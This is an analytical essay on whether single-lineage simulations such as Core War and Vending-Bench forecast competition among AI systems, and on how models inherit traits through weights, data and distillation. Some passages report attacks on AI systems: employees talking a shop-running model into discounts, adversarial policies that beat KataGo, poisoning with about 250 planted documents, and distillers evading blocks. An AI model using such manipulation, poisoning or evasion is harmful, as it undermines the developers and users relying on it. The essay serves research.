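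That year Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. According to *Project Vend* (2025), employees talked the model into discounts over the office chat. The model also gave some products away, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

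The simulation correctly predicted that an agent could handle the routine work of finding suppliers and ordering stock, and that it might lose track of the facts. It didn't predict the haggling, because its customers were a formula that turned prices into sales. The two tests also used different models and tools, so the customers can't account for the whole difference, but customers in the original simulation had no way to ask for a staff discount.

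Andon Labs later released a second version of the benchmark, with suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The company had learned about such problems from its real machines. The real shop also did better in a second phase, when Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking costs and customers. A forecast based only on the first month would have proved too pessimistic within a year.

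### How to show that a result does not depend on the design

The convergence in the Core War study is worth testing more strictly. Researchers could add the missing control without selection, use several editing models, and repeat the runs with cores of different sizes and with a fitness formula that rewards a warrior for kills or for peaceful survival. If the warriors grew more alike under all the formulas and models, but not in the control, competition would be the best explanation. The amount of convergence could vary, since the claim is only about its direction.

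It would help if the people choosing the designs did not know which ones favoured the result. Separate teams could each build a contest from the same short description of the real situation, such as "two companies' agents negotiate over deliveries every day for a year", and choose their own payoffs and rules. Differences between their results would show how much the outcome depends on choices the description leaves open.

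Researchers can also search for the smallest change that reverses a finding. In Axelrod's first tournament, removing one of the fifteen programs can change the winner, but across hundreds of thousands of different draws, the winner is almost always "nice", meaning it is never the first to defect. If researchers published that smallest change with the finding, readers would know what to look for in the real world. For example, if a forecast about negotiating agents fails once 1% of messages are lost, a company can count how many of its own messages are lost.

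None of these tests can reveal a flaw that all the designs share. Every version of Vending-Bench that simulated customers with a formula would have missed the haggling. To catch such a flaw, researchers have to record the simulation's predictions before the real system opens, including which agents will make a profit and how they will fail, and then compare those predictions with what happens.

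## One line of descent compared with many adapting at once

In every Core War run by Kumar and colleagues, only the newest warrior changes, while the earlier champions stay fixed. Having 96 runs doesn't make up for this, because warriors from different runs never met. They faced similar challenges separately and gradually came to behave similarly. If many warriors adapted at once, each would also change the challenges the others faced. That could make them more alike, if one strategy beats all the others, or less alike, if warriors gain an advantage from strategies the others haven't adapted to.

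The rerun by Donaghy and Rastogi comes closer to many lines adapting at once, since its four lines swapped champions after every round. Each line competed against the champions it received, but the algorithm also copied a champion into the recipient's grid if its cell there was empty, and the recipient's model could then edit it. In groups of four different models, 42% to 48% of received champions landed in an empty cell, compared with 9% to 35% in groups of four identical models. The mixed groups may have done better because they faced more varied opponents or because they borrowed more useful code, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

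### Rock, paper, scissors by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, a single line of descent can go round in a circle even though each champion beats its predecessor. Suppose the line starts with rock, and each new champion has to beat only the latest one. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and then rock replaces scissors and the cycle repeats.

If the second new champion has to answer both rock and paper, the scores are different:

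| Candidate | Against rock | Against paper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Paper wins, so the line stays where it is at first. As papers accumulate in the history, scissors becomes the better answer. The line keeps cycling through the three moves, but more slowly as the history grows. If it changes only when another move is strictly better, it plays paper for three rounds, then scissors for six, rock for nine and paper for twelve.

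Answering the whole history also reduces the number of cycles a researcher would count. In rock-paper-scissors, a cycle is any trio of one rock, one paper and one scissors. The first ten champions contain 36 such trios if each champion answers only the last, but 18 if each answers the whole history. The count halves even though the game is just as circular. This could explain some of the 77% drop in cycles in the Core War study, although Core War warriors fight their whole history together in one shared core rather than one opponent at a time.

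### When all three adapt together

Now suppose that a large population contains all three strategies, and that each spreads when it scores above the average. The replicator equation describes how the shares change:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^{\mathsf T}Ax\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, and $\dot x_i$ is the rate at which that share changes. The matrix $A$ lists what each strategy scores against each other one, so $(Ax)_i$ is the average score of strategy $i$ in the current population, and $x^{\mathsf T}Ax$ is the average over everybody. In rock-paper-scissors the overall average is always zero, which leaves

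$$\dot x_R = x_R(x_S - x_P),\qquad \dot x_P = x_P(x_R - x_S),\qquad \dot x_S = x_S(x_P - x_R).$$

In a population of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock beats the 20% that play scissors and loses to the 30% that play paper, so its average score is −0.1 and its share falls at a rate of 0.05. Paper scores 0.3 and grows at a rate of 0.09. Scissors scores −0.2 and shrinks at a rate of 0.04. Paper keeps growing until rock is scarce, and then scissors grows because it beats paper.

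These equations keep the product $x_R x_P x_S$ constant, at 0.03 in the example. The product would have to be about 0.037 for the population to settle with one third playing each strategy, and zero for a strategy to disappear, so neither happens and the shares cycle indefinitely.

The outcome depends on the payoffs. If a win scores 2 and a loss scores -1, the three strategies' shares spiral in towards one third each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores -2, they spiral outwards until one strategy becomes so rare that bad luck could wipe it out. If scissors dies out first, paper then takes over completely and the race ends, even though a single newcomer playing scissors would beat paper.

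The single line gets the order of the leaders right, since paper follows rock and scissors follows paper there just as they do in a population. But paper is the best answer to rock whether a win earns 1 or 2, so a line that answers only the latest champion looks the same under all three sets of stakes. It therefore cannot show whether a real population would settle, keep circulating or lose some of its strategies.

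Larger models also show lasting change. In *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models* (2024), many strains evolve at once, and for a wide range of settings they reach a steady state in which new mutants keep invading at an undiminished rate. Invasion becomes steadily harder only at a special value of one parameter. The starting conditions do not affect which steady state follows. This supports pattern prediction, because the kind of turnover was predictable even though the strains kept changing. It also suggests that the slowdown within each Core War run, which Kumar and colleagues partly expected from their growing stock of fixed opponents, may not predict how populations without such a stock evolve.

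### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

A game with cycles can still have a safe strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, with each move equally likely, breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows the plan. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has strategies of this kind.

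Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who changes strategy cannot hurt a player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy's exploitability as its worst-case loss relative to equilibrium.

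In such games, one line of descent can stand in for many if it finds an equilibrium strategy, because that strategy would be safe in every match, however many lineages were adapting elsewhere. But it might not win much. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing at random only draws, on average, against someone who always chooses rock.

When motives are mixed, the guarantee fails because an opponent can hurt both sides at once. Suppose two purchasing agents must use the same message format, A or B, to complete an order. Both using A is an equilibrium, and so is both using B. An agent trained only with users of A follows an equilibrium strategy, but it completes no orders with a partner that uses B.

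With more than two players, the guarantee no longer holds, even when the gains and losses still add up to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and any player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses 2. But if two players switch together, the one left on heads loses 2. Even a player who chooses at random loses 1 on average against two who always match. The two could match without conspiring, since two agents running on the same model might tend to make the same choice.

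### Training against a whole population

AI developers have several methods for avoiding the problems of a single line of descent. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new strategy is the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. The slow cycle of three papers, six scissors and nine rocks was an example. In two-player zero-sum games, the average over the whole history approaches an equilibrium, but the latest strategy may not. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest strategy is always a single move that another move beats, so a developer who releases only the latest champion loses the protection the method was meant to provide.

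Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, calculate which mix of strategies to play. The algorithm keeps a set of strategies, works out an equilibrium among them, trains a best response to that equilibrium and adds it to the set. In rock-paper-scissors, if it starts with rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium is then to play each a third of the time, and the algorithm stops because nothing beats that mix. Kumar and colleagues describe fictitious self-play and PSRO as closely related to their own algorithm, which neither averages past strategies nor calculates an equilibrium.

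League training, as in AlphaStar, goes further towards parallel adaptation because the exploiters and the main agents keep changing at the same time. All these methods are still partial remedies. In complex games, they only approximate the best responses, so a league can miss a weakness that none of its agents finds. The mathematical guarantee also covers only two-player zero-sum games.

These methods are also difficult to use for forecasting because developers designed them to suppress cycling, and no one suppresses it in a market where each company trains against the rivals it expects to meet next quarter. A well-run league may therefore give a misleading picture of how competitors behave, even when it produces an excellent player.

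### Measuring progress when the rivals move

Scores against current rivals can stay flat whether everyone improves or nobody does. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed telling these cases apart by saving the competitors and playing each one against those of earlier generations, as *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) explains. Doing increasingly well in these matches is historical progress. Global progress also requires doing well against later generations. The line that cycles through rock, paper and scissors fails the replay test because scissors beats paper but loses to rock, which came earlier.

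Another method, the dominance tournament of Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, adds a champion to the record only if it beats every champion already there. In rock-paper-scissors, a record that began with rock would stop at paper however long the contest ran, because scissors beats paper but loses to rock. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) used 288 games for each comparison, with food in different places on the board, so that a lucky layout could not decide the result.

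Researchers developed such tests because coevolution often stalled. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes populations that cycle without improving, and contests in which one side gets so far ahead that neither can learn. If a beginner loses to a grandmaster with every opening, neither player learns which openings are better. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack drew attention to what they called mediocre stable states, in which competitors settle into undemanding play. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, likewise caution that predators and prey do not inevitably drive each other to greater extremes.

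The simplest outside measure is a fixed panel of opponents, such as the 317 human programs in the Core War study. But Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) point out in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* that a rising average against a fixed panel can mislead, because the average also rises when selection merely removes the worst founders and produces nothing new. They had twelve prompts for a negotiating agent compete and combine, and counted a run as successful only if the final average beat the best founder. No run passed when a language model rewrote whole prompts, but every run passed when the researchers instead added short rules drawn from a rival's behaviour to an otherwise unchanged prompt. The task, scoring and model were the same, so the method of making new variants determined whether competition produced anything better than the original prompts.

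### Go programs and opponents from outside their line

A more basic limit of a fixed panel is that it can't include a strategy nobody has invented yet. Go shows how much this can matter. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by self-play and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues report that this adversary won 97% of games against a 2022 version of the program.

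The adversary is a poor Go player, but it beats KataGo by steering it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger to the group until it is too late. KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle even though KataGo plays at a superhuman level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

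KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won again. Tseng and colleagues then simulated an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved defender. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games.

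The final defender beat all eight earlier attackers, losing only a small share of games, so the simulated arms race appears successful on Cliff and Miller's test. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had never met the earlier defenders, it won 81% of games against the final one, and its training used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender's. The defender examined 512 positions per move in those games. When it examined 4,096, the new attacker won only 4%, so the defence gave some protection. The ninth attacker in the original line, which had received more training, still won 42% when the defender examined 65,536.

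Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so a safe strategy exists, but nine rounds of attack and defence did not produce one. It is therefore risky to assume that the best Core War warrior's generality of about 85% would protect it against a determined rival. None of the 317 human programs in that test was written to beat it. Kumar and colleagues also evolved specialists against single human programs, and together these specialists beat most of those programs, which suggests that a fixed opponent is easy to beat in Core War too.

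The Go attackers also practised against a frozen defender, an advantage that rivals outside a laboratory may lack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. A defender that could retrain during the contest might do much better, and the result would then depend partly on how quickly each side could respond.

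### Teachers and students

In *PopuLoRA*, teachers and students respond to each other. The main experiment had four of each, all small sets of extra weights attached to the same 7-billion-parameter model. A teacher received a higher reward the less often its student solved a problem, but no reward if the student never solved it. Every ten training steps, altered or combined copies of the best teachers and students replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student.

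The rule about unsolved problems kept either side from getting so far ahead that the contest stalled. It also made the contest partly cooperative, since a teacher needed its student to succeed sometimes. The alternating lead is therefore evidence about a contest designed to keep going.

For comparison, a single model set problems for itself. It settled on problems it could almost always solve, some as trivial as multiplying a number by three, which is very close to a mediocre stable state. The teachers' programs, by contrast, grew more complex. Their students did better than the single model on outside tests, averaging 27.0% against its 17.3% on a set of recent programming-contest problems, even though they had solved a smaller share of their problems during training. A researcher comparing only the training scores would therefore have wrongly ranked the single model higher.

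One teacher and one student were enough to prevent the collapse. The swings in the lead were mild with one pair, clear with four of each and strongest with eight of each, although the largest run stopped at half the usual length. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a simulation with two lineages would predict that the lead alternates but underestimate the size of the swings. All the runs used the same base model and one kind of task, and the populations used more computing power in total than the single model they outperformed.

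### A market with twenty lineages

Having many lineages does not guarantee that they adapt to one another. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues began with twenty lineages, but its agents affected each other only by competing to be copied. Selection alone still led to 94% accuracy in the market where errors cost money and 10% in the one where tokens did.

In each round, the control without payments removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen survivors. Chance alone cut the twenty founding lineages to an average of 6.7. The 5.1 lineages that survived when errors cost money should be compared with that figure rather than with twenty, and the difference is modest. It is also hard to interpret exactly, because the market where errors cost money replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the control.

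The market that charged for tokens replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost the same as the control, so differences in turnover affect this comparison less. Only 1.3 founding lineages survived in that market, and the largest accounted for 93% of the final agents, compared with 32% in the control.

A population can therefore become uniform because one family takes it over. This differs from the convergence in Core War, where lines with separate ancestors came to perform alike. The difference matters for forecasts because agents that share an ancestor may also share weaknesses unrelated to their success. This kind of takeover can't happen in a single line of champions, because there are no other families to displace.

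### Language-model agents in a replicator model

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, applied the replicator equation to agents that write programs to play on their behalf. All the agents used Kimi-K2, but each had one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps. After each round, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers measured the average payoff of each type against each other type, then used those averages to calculate which types would spread.

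They did this for two games, the Coin Game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix in this game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Neither game produced lasting cycles, so parallel competition does not always lead to them.

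Two stable outcomes mean that the starting shares can decide the result. A simple calculation shows how, with Axelrod's payoffs and matches of ten rounds. Two copies of Tit for Tat earn 30 points each. Tit for Tat earns 9 against a program that always defects, which earns 14, and two defectors earn 10 each. If a share $x$ of the population plays Tit for Tat, it does better than the defectors when

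$$30x + 9(1-x) > 14x + 10(1-x),$$

that is, when $x$ is more than 1/17, or about 6%. Above that share Tit for Tat spreads, and below it the defectors do. A single line that starts with a defector never gets this far, because the best answer to one defector is to defect as well, for 10 points instead of 9. Cooperation succeeds only where cooperators are common enough to meet one another.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fixed the table of payoffs before calculating how each type's share of the population would change, so no type could invent a new strategy in response to those changes. Their agents did adapt during the matches that produced the table. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of their later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But each agent adapted to one opponent at a time, and the calculation relies on results from pairs also holding when many agents interact.

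### Duels and group fights

That assumption can fail badly in a fight. Fea, Boisseau and colleagues (2020), in *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels*, tested the biological hypothesis that animals evolve extreme weapons mainly where they fight one against one. For example, dung beetle species that duel tend to have large horns, while those that fight in scrambles do not. The researchers set StarCraft II's built-in computer players against one another and gave one player in each battle either 20% tougher units or a higher skill setting.

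In duels, the stronger player won far more often than expected by chance. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added opponents, and in battles with more than four players it won less often than an average player. Fea and colleagues suggest that the stronger player may have conquered more territory than it could manage, or weakened itself by attacking while others waited.

They also ran battles between ready-made armies, with no territory to conquer or economy to build. Better weapons again helped more in duels than in group fights, so overexpansion cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment allowed no alliances, and its players were scripts that never learned, so it measured how much strength helps but not how it evolves. Still, if being stronger wins fewer fights in groups, selection for strength should be weaker there too.

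This gives a reason to expect fiercer arms races where two sides face each other directly, as an intruder and a defender do, than in a market with dozens of sellers. It also makes one Core War result harder to interpret. When the history was long, the search rewarded warriors for surviving in a crowded core, but Kumar and colleagues measured generality in duels. The rise in generality shows that skill carried over from crowds of old champions to single human-written opponents, but not whether it would carry over to a crowd of rivals that are all still changing.

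### Which single-line findings should carry over

The finding most likely to hold when many lineages adapt at once is that practice against varied opponents improves performance against unfamiliar ones that stay fixed. More lineages should supply more variety, and Donaghy and Rastogi's groups of different models did at least as well on this measure as single lines. The finding that a language model and a selection rule can together produce strong competitors from weak ones doesn't depend on the number of lineages.

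The slowdown in change should not carry over to real AI systems, because it depends on a fixed stock of old champions. The reduction in cycling will probably carry over only where someone keeps old rivals and trains against them. If companies stop preparing for a tactic that has gone out of use, it can become profitable again. We also shouldn't expect high generality to protect a system from a rival that studies it, given what happened in Go.

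Lines that adapt to one another might converge more or less than isolated lines, and an experiment could settle the question for Core War. Researchers could run sixteen lines in one shared contest. In every round, each line would search for a warrior that does well against the current champions of the other fifteen, and then all sixteen would replace their champions at once. The lines would exchange no code, so borrowing could not explain any similarity between them. A comparison group of sixteen isolated lines would have the same starting warriors and the same number of calls to the language model. In a third group, the lines would meet, but warriors would survive at random.

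Each arrangement would need perhaps twenty repetitions, some with duels and others with group battles. The researchers would save every champion and replay it against earlier and later ones. At the end, they would train new attackers against the winners, once with the winners frozen and once with them adapting in response.

The convergence finding would be much stronger if the sixteen interacting lines grew as similar as the isolated ones, and more similar than the lines whose survival depended on chance. They might instead divide into roles, such as bombers, replicators and scanners, with roughly the same mix in every repetition. The mix would then be predictable, but it would be wrong to forecast that competing AI systems will all become alike.

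## How real AI systems copy and descend from one another

In the proposed contest between sixteen Core War lines, the lines may not exchange code, so that copying can't be mistaken for convergence. AI developers, however, download one another's models, train on one another's outputs and reuse one another's prompts and tools. A simulation of competition among deployed AI systems would therefore have to include many competitors that are related.

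### What a system can inherit

People can copy each part of an AI system separately. A model's weights are a file, so people can copy them exactly. Anyone can copy open weights, but a closed model's weights normally stay on its developer's servers. Developers turn a copy into a new model in four main ways. They can fine-tune it, training it further on new data, or leave it unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. They can also quantize it, storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers, or merge its weights with those of other models.

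Training data can pass traits between models that share no weights, and a small amount may be enough. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, cites a finding that about 250 planted documents gave models with 600 million to 13 billion weights a rare behaviour, even though the larger models were trained on up to twenty times as much data.

Prompts are as easy to copy as any other text, and programs can now rewrite them too. *T-GADE* (2026) lists several methods for doing this. EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts, and Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions for changing them. FunSearch similarly evolves programs, which a language model proposes and a computer runs to test.

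| What is inherited | Who copies it | How long copying takes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone if they are open | Minutes to hours | Further training towards a chosen goal, merging, rounding |
| Training data | Developers who collect, buy or generate it | Until the next training run, often weeks or months | Deliberate filtering, with some accidents of sampling |
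| Prompts | Developers, customers, other AI systems | Seconds | Deliberate rewriting |
| Tools and surrounding software | Engineers and coding agents | Minutes to install, longer to adapt | Deliberate edits, usually followed by tests |

Most of these changes are deliberate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows what can happen when changes are accidental. In this experiment, a language model writes out its "genome", a program from which a new model develops. Each of three generations had 20 offspring, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The other 17 had copying errors, and none of them could reproduce. One error garbled the file name under which the program saved the new model, so the system running the experiment didn't find it. A harmless error appeared and passed to later generations only after the researchers added over a thousand characters of comments, which the computer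 never executes.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

The largest public record of descent among models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers who upload a model derived from another can name its parent in a tag. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and used these tags to draw family trees. The tree that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models in five generations. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

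To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, including their licences, supported languages and tasks. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

If models changed at random, siblings would resemble their parent more than each other. For example, if a parent has 100 traits and each of its two children changes ten at random, each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other. If eight of the ten changes are the same in both children, the children share 96. Real sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, so the developers of separate derivatives seem to be changing their models in similar ways.

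The changes also tended to go in particular directions. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. Of these changes, 84% followed the ordering of the 20 most common licences that fitted them best. Choosing the best ordering inflates that figure somewhat, but random changes would fit any ordering much less well. The task changed in 23% of pairs. Derivatives tended to support fewer languages than their parents, with English usually among them, and their documentation was about half as long.

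These changes belong to the second term of the Price equation, which covers change during copying. Permissive licences could become more common on Hugging Face even if every model had the same number of offspring, so a simulation in which only selection has a direction would leave out part of what happens there.

However, sibling models may have similar metadata labels partly because the same fine-tuning software filled them in, and Laufer and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers changed in parallel. The family trees they built also depend on what developers chose to report.

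### A few founders and many dead ends

By February 2026 the site had grown to 2.56 million models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found usable records of descent for about 29% of them. Its final network had 685,139 models, including about 270,000 adapters, 244,000 fine-tuned models, 125,000 quantized models and 14,000 merged ones.

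Only 29,286 models in the network had both a recorded parent and recorded offspring, so roughly 95% of derivatives were dead ends. For the rest, Wei and colleagues asked whether developers built on the derivative or went back to its parent. If $X$ later models descend only from the derivative, $Z$ only from its parent and $Y$ from both, the derivative scores

$$\frac{X - Z}{X + Y + Z}.$$

With three models of the first kind, two of the second and one of the third, the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The score averaged −0.53 over the first 90 days after a derivative's release, so developers mostly went back to the parent. In Core War, each new champion came from earlier champions. The trees on Hugging Face look more like stars, with a few popular models at the centre and many derivatives that have no descendants of their own.

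New abilities can also depend on a few founding models. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the earlier dataset to study how the ability to handle images as well as text spread. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunings of text-generation models, only 50 produced a model labelled as having this ability. Fine-tuned versions of models that already had it usually kept it, and three parent models accounted for almost half of the recorded fine-tunings among image-and-text models. About 60% of the models with this ability had no recorded parent. Many of them probably contain a text model, as Cebrian notes, but engineers had to combine it with an image system, which ordinary fine-tuning rarely does.

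Merging models from different family trees joins those trees. The largest connected group that Wei and colleagues found contains 43.7% of the network and has several founders, including GPT-2, BERT and Qwen1.5-7B. It would have only one founder if every model had at most one parent. Laufer and colleagues had suggested that merging might eventually connect nearly all models.

Merging can also combine abilities that evolved separately, much as sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from two lineages. In Gilestro's experiments, merged language models outperformed all their specialist parents. But models that have learned conflicting conventions may become impossible to merge. Methods for tracing descent often leave merging out. For example, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the founder has exactly one parent and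 that no intermediate model is missing.

### Distillation

A developer can also copy abilities from a model whose weights are secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant only a 2015 technique that trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible answer. Today, developers usually train the student on the teacher's text.

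AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a typical case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The new model learned from the output of two OpenAI models, but its weights descend only from Qwen, so a family tree based on weights would not show its connection to OpenAI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), for instance, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights.

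In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI, three US security agencies, accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through distillation. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models.

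Others think this exaggerates the role of distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that a teacher model's outputs give a student model a very good start in learning to reason, but argues that Chinese companies would not slow down much without those outputs.

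The number of tokens measures how much was copied, but not how much the copying improved the student models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs. Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, so only later versions could have learned from GPT-5.

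The dispute is mainly about how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. It matters less for whether AI lineages are separate, because both sides accept that distillation is common, and distillation can pass on a teacher model's tendencies even when its contribution is modest.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used GPT-4o data to train an earlier model, Kimi K2. If both accounts are right, and K2.5 kept some of what K2 had learned, then traits of an OpenAI model may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese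 company's models.

In Core War, a strong opponent is only something to beat, but an AI company can also use distillation to train its model on a strong rival's answers. Companies that are behind can therefore gain part of the leader's advantage. Leaders can try to prevent this, and the effort has become an arms race of its own. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. They also report that distillers switch to other routes when a company blocks them, and test the answers for signs of tampering.

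When a model learns from a limited sample of another model's outputs, rare knowledge may be missing from the sample, and the loss can build up over generations. Gilestro shows that in a simple case this is the same process as genetic drift, the random loss of rare variants in a small population. Adding $m$ examples of real data in each generation eventually preserves about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the original diversity, as long as they are a small share of the training data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95%, however many examples come from the parent model. Protecting one particular rare fact takes far more real examples. Trained networks followed the same trend, but some lost diversity faster than the formula predicts and others more slowly.

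### How many independent competitors there are

Models can be alike even without shared weights. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open-weights models 250 factual prompts and compared the words each model was most likely to produce. They scored each pair of models by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Relationship between two models | Average overlap | After correcting for vocabulary |
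|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from the same base model | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Other models from the same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data were at least as similar as models that shared a base model, so a family tree of models should include training data. However, this method compares the words models are likely to produce and doesn't measure whether they make the same mistakes.

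*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, but also between larger and more accurate models from different developers. Possible causes include distillation, shared training data, and questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

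Correlated errors make a market less diverse than its number of products suggests. If $N$ systems make equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then averaging their answers works only as well as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent systems. With a correlation of 0.5, ten systems are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth slightly less than two. (The 60% figure is not a correlation, so it can't go into this formula.)

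Shared weaknesses matter even more in security. Suppose five companies sell intrusion detectors and each misses 10% of attacks. If the detectors fail independently, all five miss only one attack in 100,000. But if half of each detector's misses come from a weakness they all inherited, all five miss 5% of attacks, and an attacker who finds that weakness can evade every one of them.

Related systems don't always act alike. In the arithmetic market, every agent ran on the same model, yet selection among prompts raised accuracy under one payment rule and lowered it under the other. Differences between models also have some effect, since Donaghy and Rastogi's mixed groups covered more of the behaviour grid in Core War than groups of identical models. A forecaster would have to count separately how many systems share a weakness and how many follow the same strategy.

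### The unit of selection

In biology, a "unit of selection" is whatever varies, reproduces and inherits as a whole. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proposes that in AI this unit is the whole trained model, together with its lineage. On this view, training is like an organism's growth, and selection happens afterwards, when people decide which finished models to deploy, fine-tune, distill or abandon. Training and selection can favour different things, since a model may learn to predict text during training, but developers may keep it because it does well on benchmarks or users like it.

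Dalla Riva shows that selection tends to favour models that preserve the distinctions their tasks require, if fitness depends only on how well a model's internal distinctions serve those tasks. A population of very small language models showed a weak but persistent trend of this kind. However, the argument rests on the assumption that a model's fitness doesn't depend on which other models are around, which is false in rock-paper-scissors and in any arms race where success depends on the current rivals. Dalla Riva presents the proposal as a conditional framework and considers its assumptions less plausible for commercial markets than for laboratory populations.

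Treating the whole model as the unit of selection makes sense when developers are choosing a base to build on, but less sense when customers are choosing products. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its customer-service agent but keeps the prompt, tools and stored memories. The company has stopped using the old model, but it still uses the old prompt with the new one. Zong and colleagues define an agent as both the model and its harness, so by their definition the company has created a new agent.

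The Price equation requires a count of the copies each individual leaves, but when one model is distilled from another, it is not obvious how much of the student counts as the teacher's offspring. If the student had several teachers, researchers would have to divide the credit among them, and their choice of split could change which lineage appears to be winning.

### Isolated lines, blind mutation and fixed rivals

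Isolated lines fit this record worse than any other feature built into Core War and similar simulations. The 96 Core War runs never exchanged code, while AI developers exchange weights, data and software. If commercial models became more alike, copying could explain the similarity, so it would not confirm the Core War finding. A more realistic simulation would let each line spend resources to learn from its rivals' outputs, and let the rivals try to prevent it.

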